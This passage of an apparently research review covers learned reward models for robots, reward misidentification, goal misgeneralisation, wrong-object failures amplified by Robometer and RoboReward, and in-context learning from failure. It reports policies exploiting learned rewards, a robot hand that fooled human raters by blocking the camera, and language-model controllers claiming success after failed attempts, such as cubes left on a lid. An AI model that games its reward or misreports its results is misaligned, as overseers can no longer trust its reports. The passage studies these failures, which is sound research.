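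Tien and colleagues found direct evidence of the same gap. They measured how far learned rewards for Feeding were from the true reward, both on the situations in the comparison data and on those that occurred during policy training. A reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from clean labels on the comparison data (0.136 against 0.165), but farther from it during policy training (0.164 against 0.130).

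As a remedy, the researchers penalised policies for leaving familiar situations, using a second network to estimate how unfamiliar each situation was, but the policies got worse. The researchers suspect that the policies learned to exploit the second network too. Other penalties might work better, but a learned penalty can have the same weakness as a learned reward.

### The hand in front of the camera

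So far, every label except the deliberately noisy ones has been correct. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the people comparing its attempts mistakenly thought it was grasping the object.

A reward model that agreed with all those judgements would still have been wrong about the goal. More comparisons from the same people and the same camera angle would have strengthened the error. The robot had already produced the informative failure, and people only needed to be able to recognise it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

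### Red cubes and still water

In other cases, the labels are correct but two cues always occur together. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to handle the larger of two cubes. Each comparison paired an attempt on the larger cube with one on the smaller cube. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training.

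A reward model that learned this task from images chose the better attempt 83% of the time, but only 17% of the time after the researchers swapped the colours. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was mostly following colour. For the pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. In a related test with measurements instead of images, increasing the number of comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 barely helped the standard method.

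The researchers address this by asking for the reason behind a choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction in the reward model's internal space, and training makes the difference between the options along that direction account for the choice. With images and two training tasks, this raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 17% to 71%. With four tasks, accuracy reached 96%, compared with 53% for a model that learned all four without reasons. The reasons in these experiments were automatically generated and correct, but people's explanations may be vague or wrong.

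*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies the same problem in six small grid worlds. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded attempts go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success as accurately as reaching the goal does. An agent that learns to value still water can then get the learned reward by stopping anywhere.

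IMPEC is designed to get more information from a fixed set of attempts. It picks the attempt whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward, then has people compare that attempt with others until its place in an ordered list is clear. The list implies a preference for every pair. If people answer consistently, ranking 100 attempts takes fewer than 600 comparisons and yields 4,950 labels.

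With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest water task and from 8.7 to 17.7 in one with lava. It made little difference in two of the other tasks. Returns improved mostly because fewer training runs settled on the wrong goal, but there were only five runs per task, and the researchers describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC also has to choose from attempts already recorded. If the robot never stops away from the goal in any of them, ranking them can't show whether the reward is for reaching the goal or for standing still.

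*Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) expresses a similar limit mathematically. Its bound on how far an offline policy can fall short has one term that depends on which recorded actions receive reward labels and another that depends only on the log. Better labelling can shrink the first term but not the second.

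Rewards that aren't learned from comparisons can also rely on misleading cues. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined rewards that two automatic systems, Eureka and URDP, had designed for 20 robot-hand tasks. Spurious correlations affected 10.4% of Eureka's rewards and 4.7% of URDP's. Agents could earn high rewards from these while failing the task.

### When the reward is right and the policy is wrong

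A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun character did. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in a changed environment still acts capably but pursues something other than what the reward specifies. Engineers can distinguish it from reward misidentification by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward. The learned feeding reward gives a high score to a spoon behind the head, whereas the CoinRun reward gives nothing to a character that runs past the coin, so repairing the CoinRun reward would not help.

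Goal misgeneralisation is easy to miss in a success rate, which can look like partial understanding of the goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels after the coin had moved, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent didn't seek out the coin, so the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The amount of variety needed to prevent the error differs between tasks. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze where the reward was cheese near the top right corner. Agents there kept relying on the location until the cheese appeared over quite a large area.

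Another maze had no positional cue. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they picked the gem 89% of the time. The training reward fits both a colour goal and a shape goal, so someone has to supply the missing information through more varied training or in some other way.

### Would practice produce the missing failures?

A robot's own practice can expose some of these errors, because a policy that optimises a wrong reward soon produces behaviour that people would reject. Practice may not expose errors that depend on what is in the scene if the robot can't change the scene.

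| What training picked up | Attempt that would correct it | Would practice produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed distance to the mouth | Spoon goes behind the head | Yes, once a policy trains on the reward |
| Still water | Agent stops away from the goal | Yes, for the same reason |
| Looking like a grasp | Hand blocks the view of the object | Yes, but people have to recognise it |
| Red instead of large | Robot takes a small red cube and leaves a large blue one | Only if someone changes the cubes |
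| Running right | Character runs past the coin | Only if someone moves the coin |

Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model captured only part of the goal when people compared clips just from the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Comparing clips from throughout training generally worked better, since people could reject the odd behaviour as it appeared.

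Tien and colleagues got a less encouraging result. They collected ten attempts from the latest policy, compared these with one another and with the older attempts, updated the reward model and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't show why the new failures had so little effect. The older comparisons may have outnumbered the new ones, or each correction may have led the policy to a new error.

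Even when practice repairs the policy, the reward may remain wrong in situations the policy didn't reach. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch. A plausible reason is that the first policy's failures corrected the reward only in the situations it reached. The new policy may make mistakes that the first had stopped making or never made.

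Engineers can also look for likely errors before the final training. Dandapanthula and colleagues first optimise a model against the uncorrected reward, then ask experts to label samples of its outputs, with extra weight on rarer ones. In their experiments with language models, correcting the reward with these labels reduced reward exploitation, but correcting it with labels on the original model's typical outputs did not. The method assumes that the uncorrected reward is fairly close to the true one, which engineers usually can't verify. For a robot, the equivalent would be to train a trial policy in simulation and show people its highest-scoring attempts.

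In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) train a reward model without labelled failures. The model learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next, and scores the robot by how closely the actual change matches the predicted one in direction and size. They report less exploitation of the reward and better policies, including on real robots. This reward would probably penalise a spoon that continued past the mouth, because no successful demonstration moves that way. It would be less useful for the cubes if every demonstration showed the arm picking up a large red one, because "large" and "red" would fit those demonstrations equally well as the goal.

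## Can practice make a robot better at the task and at the wrong task at once?

Most of the learned rewards in the previous section served a single task. General-purpose reward models are designed to score almost any short task from video, so an error in one of them can affect many policies. Luo and colleagues trained a robot arm using rewards from two such models, Robometer and RoboReward. The arm became more likely to complete the instructed task, but also more likely to perform the same action on the wrong object.

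### Two general-purpose reward models

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a video of a robot's attempt from 1 to 5, given the instruction. They used 45,072 scored examples. Large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so the researchers had to manufacture failures. They kept the video of a successful attempt and had language models write a new instruction that the attempt would fail or only partly satisfy, which they call "inverse-HER" because it reverses hindsight relabelling. They also cut successful videos short and added real failures that people had scored. Without the manufactured failures, the average error of the smaller of the two RoboReward models rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on test examples that people had checked.

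Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, used over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and some videos of people. Robometer takes eight frames and predicts how far the task has progressed in each, and the probability that the robot has finished. A successful recording can be labelled with progress rising from 0 to 1, but a failed attempt has no such obvious labels, since the robot may get close and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues therefore use failures mainly in comparisons, where the model compares two videos for the same instruction and picks the better one. Other comparisons pair videos of two different tasks, and the video that doesn't match the instruction is labelled as 0 progress. In a controlled test on unfamiliar LIBERO tasks, adding failed attempts raised the agreement between the model's ranking and the true one from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

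Both teams examined false positives, which are failures that a reward model scores as successes. Lee and colleagues give examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed, and its description of the video had the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. The researchers think false rewards also help explain why a real arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 50% of trials after practice with RoboReward, compared with 75% after practice with human labels.

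Liang and colleagues had a real robot arm practise putting a bowl on a cluttered table, and found that RoboReward frequently gave the top score when the arm moved the wrong object. Of RoboReward's 51 success predictions during practice, 45 were false, whereas all 18 of Robometer's were correct. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

### The middle drawer and the upper drawer

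In simulation, Luo and colleagues gave a robot the instruction "open the middle drawer" for a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Their main starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and instead pulled the upper drawer further open in 14.1%. They then trained copies of this policy with different rewards, keeping everything else the same, and tested each copy on the same 512 starting conditions.

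| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer, as its developers used it | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last row is the control, and its change in wrong-object failures is too small to distinguish from zero (the 95% interval is ±3.6 points). These failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five runs that used Robometer's success probability as the reward, and they also rose in three more runs with new random seeds. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the gap.

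The success rate rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of failures in which the arm had opened the wrong drawer doubled, from 17% to 34%. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the second change.

The additional wrong-object failures came mostly from attempts that had previously opened neither drawer far enough to count. Luo and colleagues ran a second study from a different starting policy and compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Among those that had opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training made the arm better at opening drawers, including the wrong one, but rarely caused it to switch from the right drawer to the wrong one.

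The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. Each row covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward.

| Policy on the real arm | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |

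The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. The effect is probably real, but its size on hardware is uncertain.

### Why Robometer passed the bowl test and failed here

A bowl looks different from the clutter around it, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position. To test how the instruction affected Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored the same recordings with different wording. Under "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to 0, so the model could distinguish between types of task. But under "open the top drawer", it incorrectly scored attempts that opened the middle drawer higher than those that opened the top one, with averages of 0.75 and 0.60. RoboReward made the same mistake by a smaller margin.

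Robometer's training included videos paired with instructions that didn't match, which should have taught it to use the instruction. But in half of those pairs, the video and instruction came from different datasets, and even pairs from the same dataset usually didn't have to involve the same action on two similar objects. The model could presumably detect many of the mismatches from the type of task or the scene.

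The error also affects when an attempt ends. Robometer's developers end an attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of real successes.

### Why both outcomes grow

Reward training, in the idealised form described earlier, multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(reward/β), then rescales. Suppose a reward model gives the cup robot 0.64 for putting the right cup on the tray and 0.61 for the wrong cup, which are Robometer's average scores for the corresponding drawer outcomes, and 0.2 for dropping a cup or doing nothing. With β = 0.2, the right cup's initial probability of 5% is multiplied by 24.5, the wrong cup's 15% by 21.1, and the remaining 80% by 2.7. After rescaling, the robot delivers the right cup 19% of the time, up from 5%, and the wrong cup 48%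 of the time, up from 15%.

Attempts with the right cup score higher and increase by a larger factor, but attempts with the wrong cup started out three times as common. Both become more common as drops and idleness become rarer. As noted earlier, under weak optimisation an outcome grows if it scores above the average of the attempts it competes with, here 0.28, even if it scores below success.

Stronger optimisation makes small differences in score matter more. The next table compares the same robot under two reward models, one that scores the wrong cup slightly lower than the right one and one that scores it slightly higher.

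| Strength of optimisation | Right cup, if the wrong one scores 0.61 | Wrong cup | Right cup, if the wrong one scores 0.70 | Wrong cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| β = 0.2 | 19% | 48% | 15% | 59% |
| β = 0.05 | 38% | 62% | 9% | 91% |
| β = 0.02 | 60% | 40% | 2% | 98% |

If the wrong cup scores 0.70, success rises at first and then collapses. Engineers often watch for that collapse as a sign that a policy is exploiting its reward. Luo and colleagues saw it in their restricted test with 24 noise sequences, where successes in one run on the drawer task fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. If the wrong cup scores 0.61, the success rate gives no warning at any strength.

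Stopping training early doesn't avoid the problem, because successes and wrong-object failures both increase from the start. In the second drawer study, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half and 3.8 by the end.

Practice can make a robot better at both the right task and the wrong one even when the reward model scores attempts exactly as its designers intended. Lee and colleagues used a second model to check their labels, and that model's instructions list a wrong object as an example of an error that deserves 3 out of 5, or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the right cup scores 1, the wrong cup 0.5 and everything else 0, training with β = 0.5 raises the chance of delivering the right cup from 5% to 23% and the wrong cup from 15% to 26%. The wrong cup's increase would shrink under stronger optimisation. Partial credit is a reasonable measure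 of progress, but it still rewards the robot for delivering the wrong cup. On the drawer task, RoboReward scored wrong-object failures much higher than 0.5, with an average of 0.95, the same as for successes.

### How a good accuracy score hides the problem

A common measure of a reward model is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 drawer attempts, but it was 0.539, barely better than guessing, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

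The overall figure is high because most failures are easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 352 had opened neither drawer far enough, and Robometer scored successes above these 91.4% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-object failures. Weighting the two groups by size gives

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850.

The overall figure would still have been 0.76 even if every wrong-object failure had outscored every success. In the second study, Robometer tended to rank wrong-object failures above successes (AUROC 0.372), yet its overall figure was still 0.813.

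This differs from the reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues found in the feeding task, where the test attempts rarely showed the spoon going past the mouth. Here the bad behaviour made up 14% of the test attempts, and averaging hid it. Engineers could have found it by scoring the wrong-object failures separately.

Lee and colleagues report that more accurate reward models led to better policies in three simulated tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. The drawer results are consistent with this, because Lee and colleagues measured policies by success rate, which rose here too. A reward model's accuracy may well predict that gain, but it does not indicate how many wrong-object failures accompany the gain.

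Reward training can amplify wrong-object failures this way only if the starting policy already produces some, and many policies do. *InstructMove* (2026) found that when π0.5 failed to reach the named object, the arm had usually picked up a different one, often similar in colour or shape. *ManipScope* (2026) breaks down 9,587 failed attempts in eleven scenes that test whether a robot can single out one object by its colour, size or position. The robot interacted only with the wrong object in 38.4% of them, with both objects in 46.1%, and only with the right one in 3.0%.

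### Predicting which arrangement will go wrong

An explanation fitted only to existing results would be less convincing, so Luo and colleagues made predictions for a second simulated task before training. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, much like the VLAs in the earlier object-swapping tests and the policies in *LIBERO-VPro* (2026). Stacking the decoy therefore mainly replaced stacking the target. For decoy stacking to become more common, it now has to score higher than successful stacks, rather than just the average attempt.

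Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from the second position, so Luo and colleagues predicted trouble only when the decoy was there. With a near-red decoy in that position, Robometer's scores averaged 0.67 for wrong-object stacks and 0.55 for correct ones. Training on those scores raised the rate of wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, while training on the true outcome eliminated them. When the two cubes were swapped, the scores averaged 0.52 for wrong-object stacks and 0.73 for correct ones, and training on Robometer reduced the rate of wrong-object stacks from 18% to zero.

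The third arrangement returned the target to the first position but alternated between the near-red decoy and the blue one. Robometer gave blue stacks very low scores. The policy chose a position in much the same way for both decoys, so the researchers predicted that the low scores for blue would steer it away from the second position altogether. A version of the formula that treated each colour separately predicted more wrong-object stacks with the near-red decoy. Training eliminated wrong-object stacks with both colours, as the researchers had expected. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two arrangements without amplification.

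### A check before training

The same reasoning gives engineers a test they can run before training a policy on a new reward model:

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

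This took between 120 and 512 attempts, at most about a tenth of the number needed for one training run. The table shows six of the nine cases in which Luo and colleagues applied it.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average they have to beat | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer with its developers' method | 0.70 | 0.63 | 14% → 25% |
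| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, decoy in the favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18% → 0% |

The check was right in all nine cases, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. This supports the rule well, but less strongly than nine independent tests would, because the cases share two tasks and a few starting policies.

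The size of the margin does not reliably predict the size of the effect across tasks. The fourth row has a margin of 0.36 and a small increase, while the fifth has a margin of 0.12 and by far the largest increase. The check predicts the direction of the effect, but the outcome also depends on how far training goes and which trade-offs are available to the policy.

Step 4 also requires someone to judge which attempts compete. In the last row of the table, wrong-object stacks scored above 0.34, the average of all attempts, so an engineer who used the drawer version of the check would have raised a false alarm. Luo and colleagues could choose the right comparison because they had swapped the cubes and seen that the policy followed position. For a new task, someone would have to run a similar test.

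On a real robot, the check also needs a person to supply the labels. Even in simulation, someone has to think of the relevant wrong outcome in advance, because the check has nothing to compare if nobody counts "opened the upper drawer" as a separate category.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check raises an alarm, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues tried penalising the robot for touching anything the instruction doesn't name, by setting the reward to zero whenever another object had moved by more than 1 mm. Training with this rule reduced successes on the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Subtracting the score an attempt would get under "open the top drawer" looked no better, since the resulting reward ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

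To solve this, they edit the scene before the reward model scores it. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the cup robot has put the blue cup on the tray, the edited frames show an empty tray and the blue cup in its original place.

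On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes went from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the edited frames raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, about the same changes as training on the simulator's own record produced. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong-object stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies, and both had similar success rates.

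To check whether re-rendering the frames alone could have changed the scores, the researchers also trained policies on frames they had re-rendered without moving anything. Three such runs on the stacking task ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks out of 128. Moving the objects back therefore caused the difference in scores.

The repair supplies the part of the goal that Robometer missed, so a person or program has to specify in the simulator which object the instruction names. The repair also hides side effects from the reward model. If the arm knocks over the blue cup while delivering the red one, the edited frames still show the blue cup standing. This did no visible harm on the drawer task, where attempts that pulled the upper drawer further open, including successful ones, became 4.7 points more common, compared with 5.0 under the simulator's record. Hiding side effects could matter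 more if nearby objects were fragile.

The repair also needs a simulator throughout training, because putting the cup back in a video is harder when the cup is real. A team that practises on hardware could instead train a separate success classifier on labelled attempts. Luo and colleagues did this for the drawer with 384 labels. When they started from the second policy and trained on the classifier's output, success rose by 15.8 points without an increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score brought no further benefit. All their experiments used small single-task policies, and the hardware trials covered only the drawer, so it is not yet known how strongly a large VLA would show the same effect.

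### False positives in other reward models

Other teams have met cruder versions of the problem. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a general vision-language model as the reward for a simulated assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task because it had learned to produce false positives. Measuring true success would reveal that failure, but in the drawer task true success was rising.

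*VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. It therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which removed many false positives among 40 hand-labelled attempts. A stricter threshold helps when the model gives "yes" a lower probability for failures than for successes. It would help little with the drawer, where both reward models were about as confident in the wrong drawer as in the right one.

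Better training data might address the cause. *Position* (2026) argues that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour. It reports that showing one model videos of real robot failures, with a score for each moment, improved its accuracy by about 10% on difficult tasks. Its example is a robot that drops a wiper partway through an attempt. Luo and colleagues recommend more specific examples, in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene, but they did not train a reward model on such data.

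A robot's own failures, in which it acted on the wrong object, could provide these examples. Relabelling already uses such attempts to train policies, and the same videos, paired with their original instruction, could train a reward model to recognise failures. Both uses require correctly identifying which drawer the arm opened, and neither Robometer nor RoboReward could do that reliably here.

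## Can a robot learn from a failed attempt without retraining?

The training methods described so far change a network's weights. A robot can also learn from a failure without retraining if its controller is a general-purpose model that reads text and images, like those that power chatbots. If the record of a failed attempt stays in the model's *context*, which is everything it can read at a given moment, the model can plan the next attempt differently with the same weights. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time* (2025), for example, an off-the-shelf vision-language model stores earlier attempts in its context and reasons about them. This learning lasts only as long as the record does.

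In the LEAF benchmark, Xie and colleagues gave six such models control of a simulated arm. After each command, the model gets two new camera images and the arm's position. It can move the gripper, look again, run its own programs or declare that it has finished. It learns whether it succeeded only when the attempt ends, and it gets no explanation. For most tasks, the scene then resets with the same hidden cause of failure in place. The model can make up to three attempts.

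### The key and the card

In one task, the robot is told to grasp the head of a brass key and turn it a quarter turn. It is also told that a red bolt slides in when the lock opens, but not which way to turn the key. Most policies turn it clockwise and hit a hard stop. Repeating the turn more carefully can't work, so the model has to infer from the stall that the key turns the other way. Xie and colleagues call this kind of obstacle a *trap*, as opposed to a *slip*, which is an error that trying again can fix, such as a missed grasp.

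In another task, a thin card lies flat on a board, and the gripper can't pinch it from above. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed at this in one recorded run. After the reset, it slid the card to the edge of the board, gripped the part that stuck out and put the card in the bin.

The table gives success rates over 120 versions of the 40 tasks.

| Model | First attempt | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
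| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.5% | 20.0% |

The instruction states the goal from the start. GPT-6 Astra was told before its first attempt that the card had to end up in the bin, so it could only learn from the failure how to get the card there. The key task comes closest to an exception, because its instruction doesn't specify which way to turn the key. But the instruction does specify the outcome, an open lock, so the direction is still part of the method. A higher score on the second or third attempt therefore shows that a model found a better method, but isn't evidence about whether a model can learn a goal from its failures.

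### What memory adds

A model is more likely to succeed within three attempts than on its first, even if it learns nothing. On the 34 tasks that reset, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on its first attempt 45% of the time. If luck alone decided each attempt, it would succeed within three attempts 83% of the time. When Xie and colleagues started a fresh session for every retry, so that the model had no memory of earlier attempts, it succeeded only 62% of the time because it repeated many of the same mistakes. With memory, it succeeded 86% of the time. Opus 5.5 succeeded 58% of the time without memory and 79% with it. Memory helped the weaker models less, adding 12.7 percentage points for Sonnet 5.5 and 10.8 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

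The researchers also varied what Opus 5.5 could remember of the 57 cases it had failed at first. It later succeeded in 14 with no record of the failed attempt, 22 with the camera images and verdicts, and 29 when the record also included the robot's reports of its position and status. With the full session, including its own commands and reasoning, it succeeded in 36. Images alone can fail to show important details, such as a gripper stopping slightly above its target height.

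Each retry in LEAF repeats the same scene, so these results don't show whether a model would apply the lesson to a different card. *RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lessons can at least carry over to a new session. GPT-6 Astra had failed one of the simulated tasks in all five trials. It then wrote instructions for itself based on those failures, and new sessions that received them succeeded in three of five trials. After it revised the instructions using the new trials, it succeeded in five of five. This is a single task with few trials, but the instructions came entirely from the robot's own attempts, and the first version drew only on failures.

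VLAs seem to benefit much less from a description of their failures. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 390 failed attempts by three general VLAs. Another model watched each failure and wrote a short correction, which the researchers added to the instruction. The VLAs then succeeded in 12.8% of cases, compared with 28.2% for a plain retry. The plain retry had an advantage because it used new random noise, while the corrected attempt reused the noise from the failure. As a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested reversed corrections, for instance with directions swapped. The VLAs succeeded in 11.8% of those cases, so the content of the correction made little difference.

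Xie and colleagues also mention the study RoboRetry, which gives VLAs context from earlier failures and separates the effect of retry cues from that of corrective language. By their description, RoboRetry too examines what helps a retry rather than what the user meant.

### Failing without knowing why

A model with a record of its failure may still misidentify the cause. Xie and colleagues gave new sessions the records of failed first attempts at eight of the harder tasks, along with varying amounts of extra information. The table shows how often a single retry succeeded.

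| What the model learned about the failure | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the attempt failed | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Also the size of the error | 53% | 50% | 25% |
| Also the hidden cause | 93% | 71% | 61% |
| Also a repair that works | 83% | 86% | 58% |

Each model started from its own 14 to 18 failures, with two retries per failure, so small differences mean little. But naming the cause of the failure helped all three models considerably. Once they knew what was wrong, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra could usually carry out a repair, while Sonnet 5.5 often carried it out badly.

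Without that information, models tended to change the wrong thing. Like a success label in training, being told only that an attempt failed doesn't identify which decision was wrong. One task uses a card with a weight hidden in one end, which tips off a shelf if the robot slides it out heavy end first. After failing this way, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid it out heavy end first again in 10 of 11 retries. When they missed the cause of a failure, they attributed it to a slip about half the time and adjusted the speed, force or distance.

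The researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol a few general rules, which told it to test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps, and change at least one named decision after each failure. With these rules, its success rate within three attempts rose from 75.0% to 90.0%, but its first-attempt rate rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

### Reporting success after a failure

In the Clear Cover task, the robot has to put two red cubes into a red box and two blue cubes into a blue box, which is covered by a nearly invisible lid. As Opus 5.5 lowered a blue cube, the gripper stopped about 2 cm too high. The model concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box and let go. It later reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified", although both blue ones lay on the lid. Four models made 36 attempts in total, and none of the models removed the lid.

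On this task and one other with a visually subtle trap, the models claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. In 69% of the false claims by GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the reasoning logs show that the model noticed something odd and explained it as normal before reporting that it had finished. The models looked at the scene again after the last release in only 14% of the false claims.

This looks like the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. But that robot had trained on people's mistaken judgments, whereas Opus 5.5 may have just been wrong about where the cubes were. When the researchers told it about the hidden cause, its success rate on the subtle failures rose from 0% to 88%. In one of these runs, on Clear Cover, it lowered the empty gripper until it touched the lid, pushed the lid off and put the cubes in the box. This is consistent with an honest mistake,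 but a model that aimed only to look successful might also have removed the lid, because leaving it in place would look bad once the prompt had mentioned it.

Asking Opus 5.5 to verify every condition of the goal raised its success rate to only 13%. The cubes look as if they are in the box when they are not, so looking again may lead to the same wrong conclusion. The model has to test what it sees by touch.

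False claims also occur in tasks without deliberate traps. Sharma and colleagues found them in 24% of the subtasks attempted by GPT-6 Astra and 39% of those attempted by Claude Opus 5. The models failed because they misunderstood what to do in the scene in only 2% to 6% of attempted subtasks. Extra context didn't help GPT-6 Astra recognise when it had finished. In each set of 50 trials, it ended 12 with a false claim without help, 12 after studying a successful attempt and 13 with written advice that it had revised.

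A model that wrongly reports success also can't learn from the failure unless it is corrected. In LEAF, the benchmark provides the correct result, but in a home a person would have to notice the cubes on the lid and tell the robot.

### When the instruction is unclear

None of the closest studies directly tests whether a robot can learn intent from failure. Such a test would need an instruction that leaves the goal open. Suppose a person says "put the cup on the tray" but wants the red cup, and the robot puts the blue one there and learns only that it failed. A general-purpose model could list the possible meanings of the instruction and try the red cup next, which an ordinary policy can't do. But it might instead attribute the failure to putting the blue cup down badly, much as the models in LEAF attributed failures to slips.

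The closest example is *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), in which customers could press a button that told a robot waiter only that "something failed". A language model, GPT-4o, then inferred what went wrong from the order and the list of completed actions. The robot delivered the right items in 21 of 38 trials (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it, including 8 in which it recovered after a customer pressed the button. Without those 8 recoveries, the success rate in the button trials would still have been 70%, so the button doesn't explain the whole difference. The robot sometimes misheard orders and sometimes misidentified objects. It had the wrong goal only when it misheard the order, and the researchers don't report how many of the 8 recoveries were of that kind.

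In other studies, the person tells the robot what they meant. *Language-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning to Solve Misunderstandings with Action Corrections* (Röder and Eppe, 2022) gives the example of a robot that hears "grasp the cube" and takes a red one when the person wanted the green one. The person adds "actually, the green", and the robot has to combine this with the first instruction so that it doesn't take a green block of another shape. Simulated robots learned to use such corrections in simpler reaching and pushing tasks, but only by retraining. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), a robot that had fetched a hex driver was told "Take a bigger one" and worked out which of the remaining tools the person meant.

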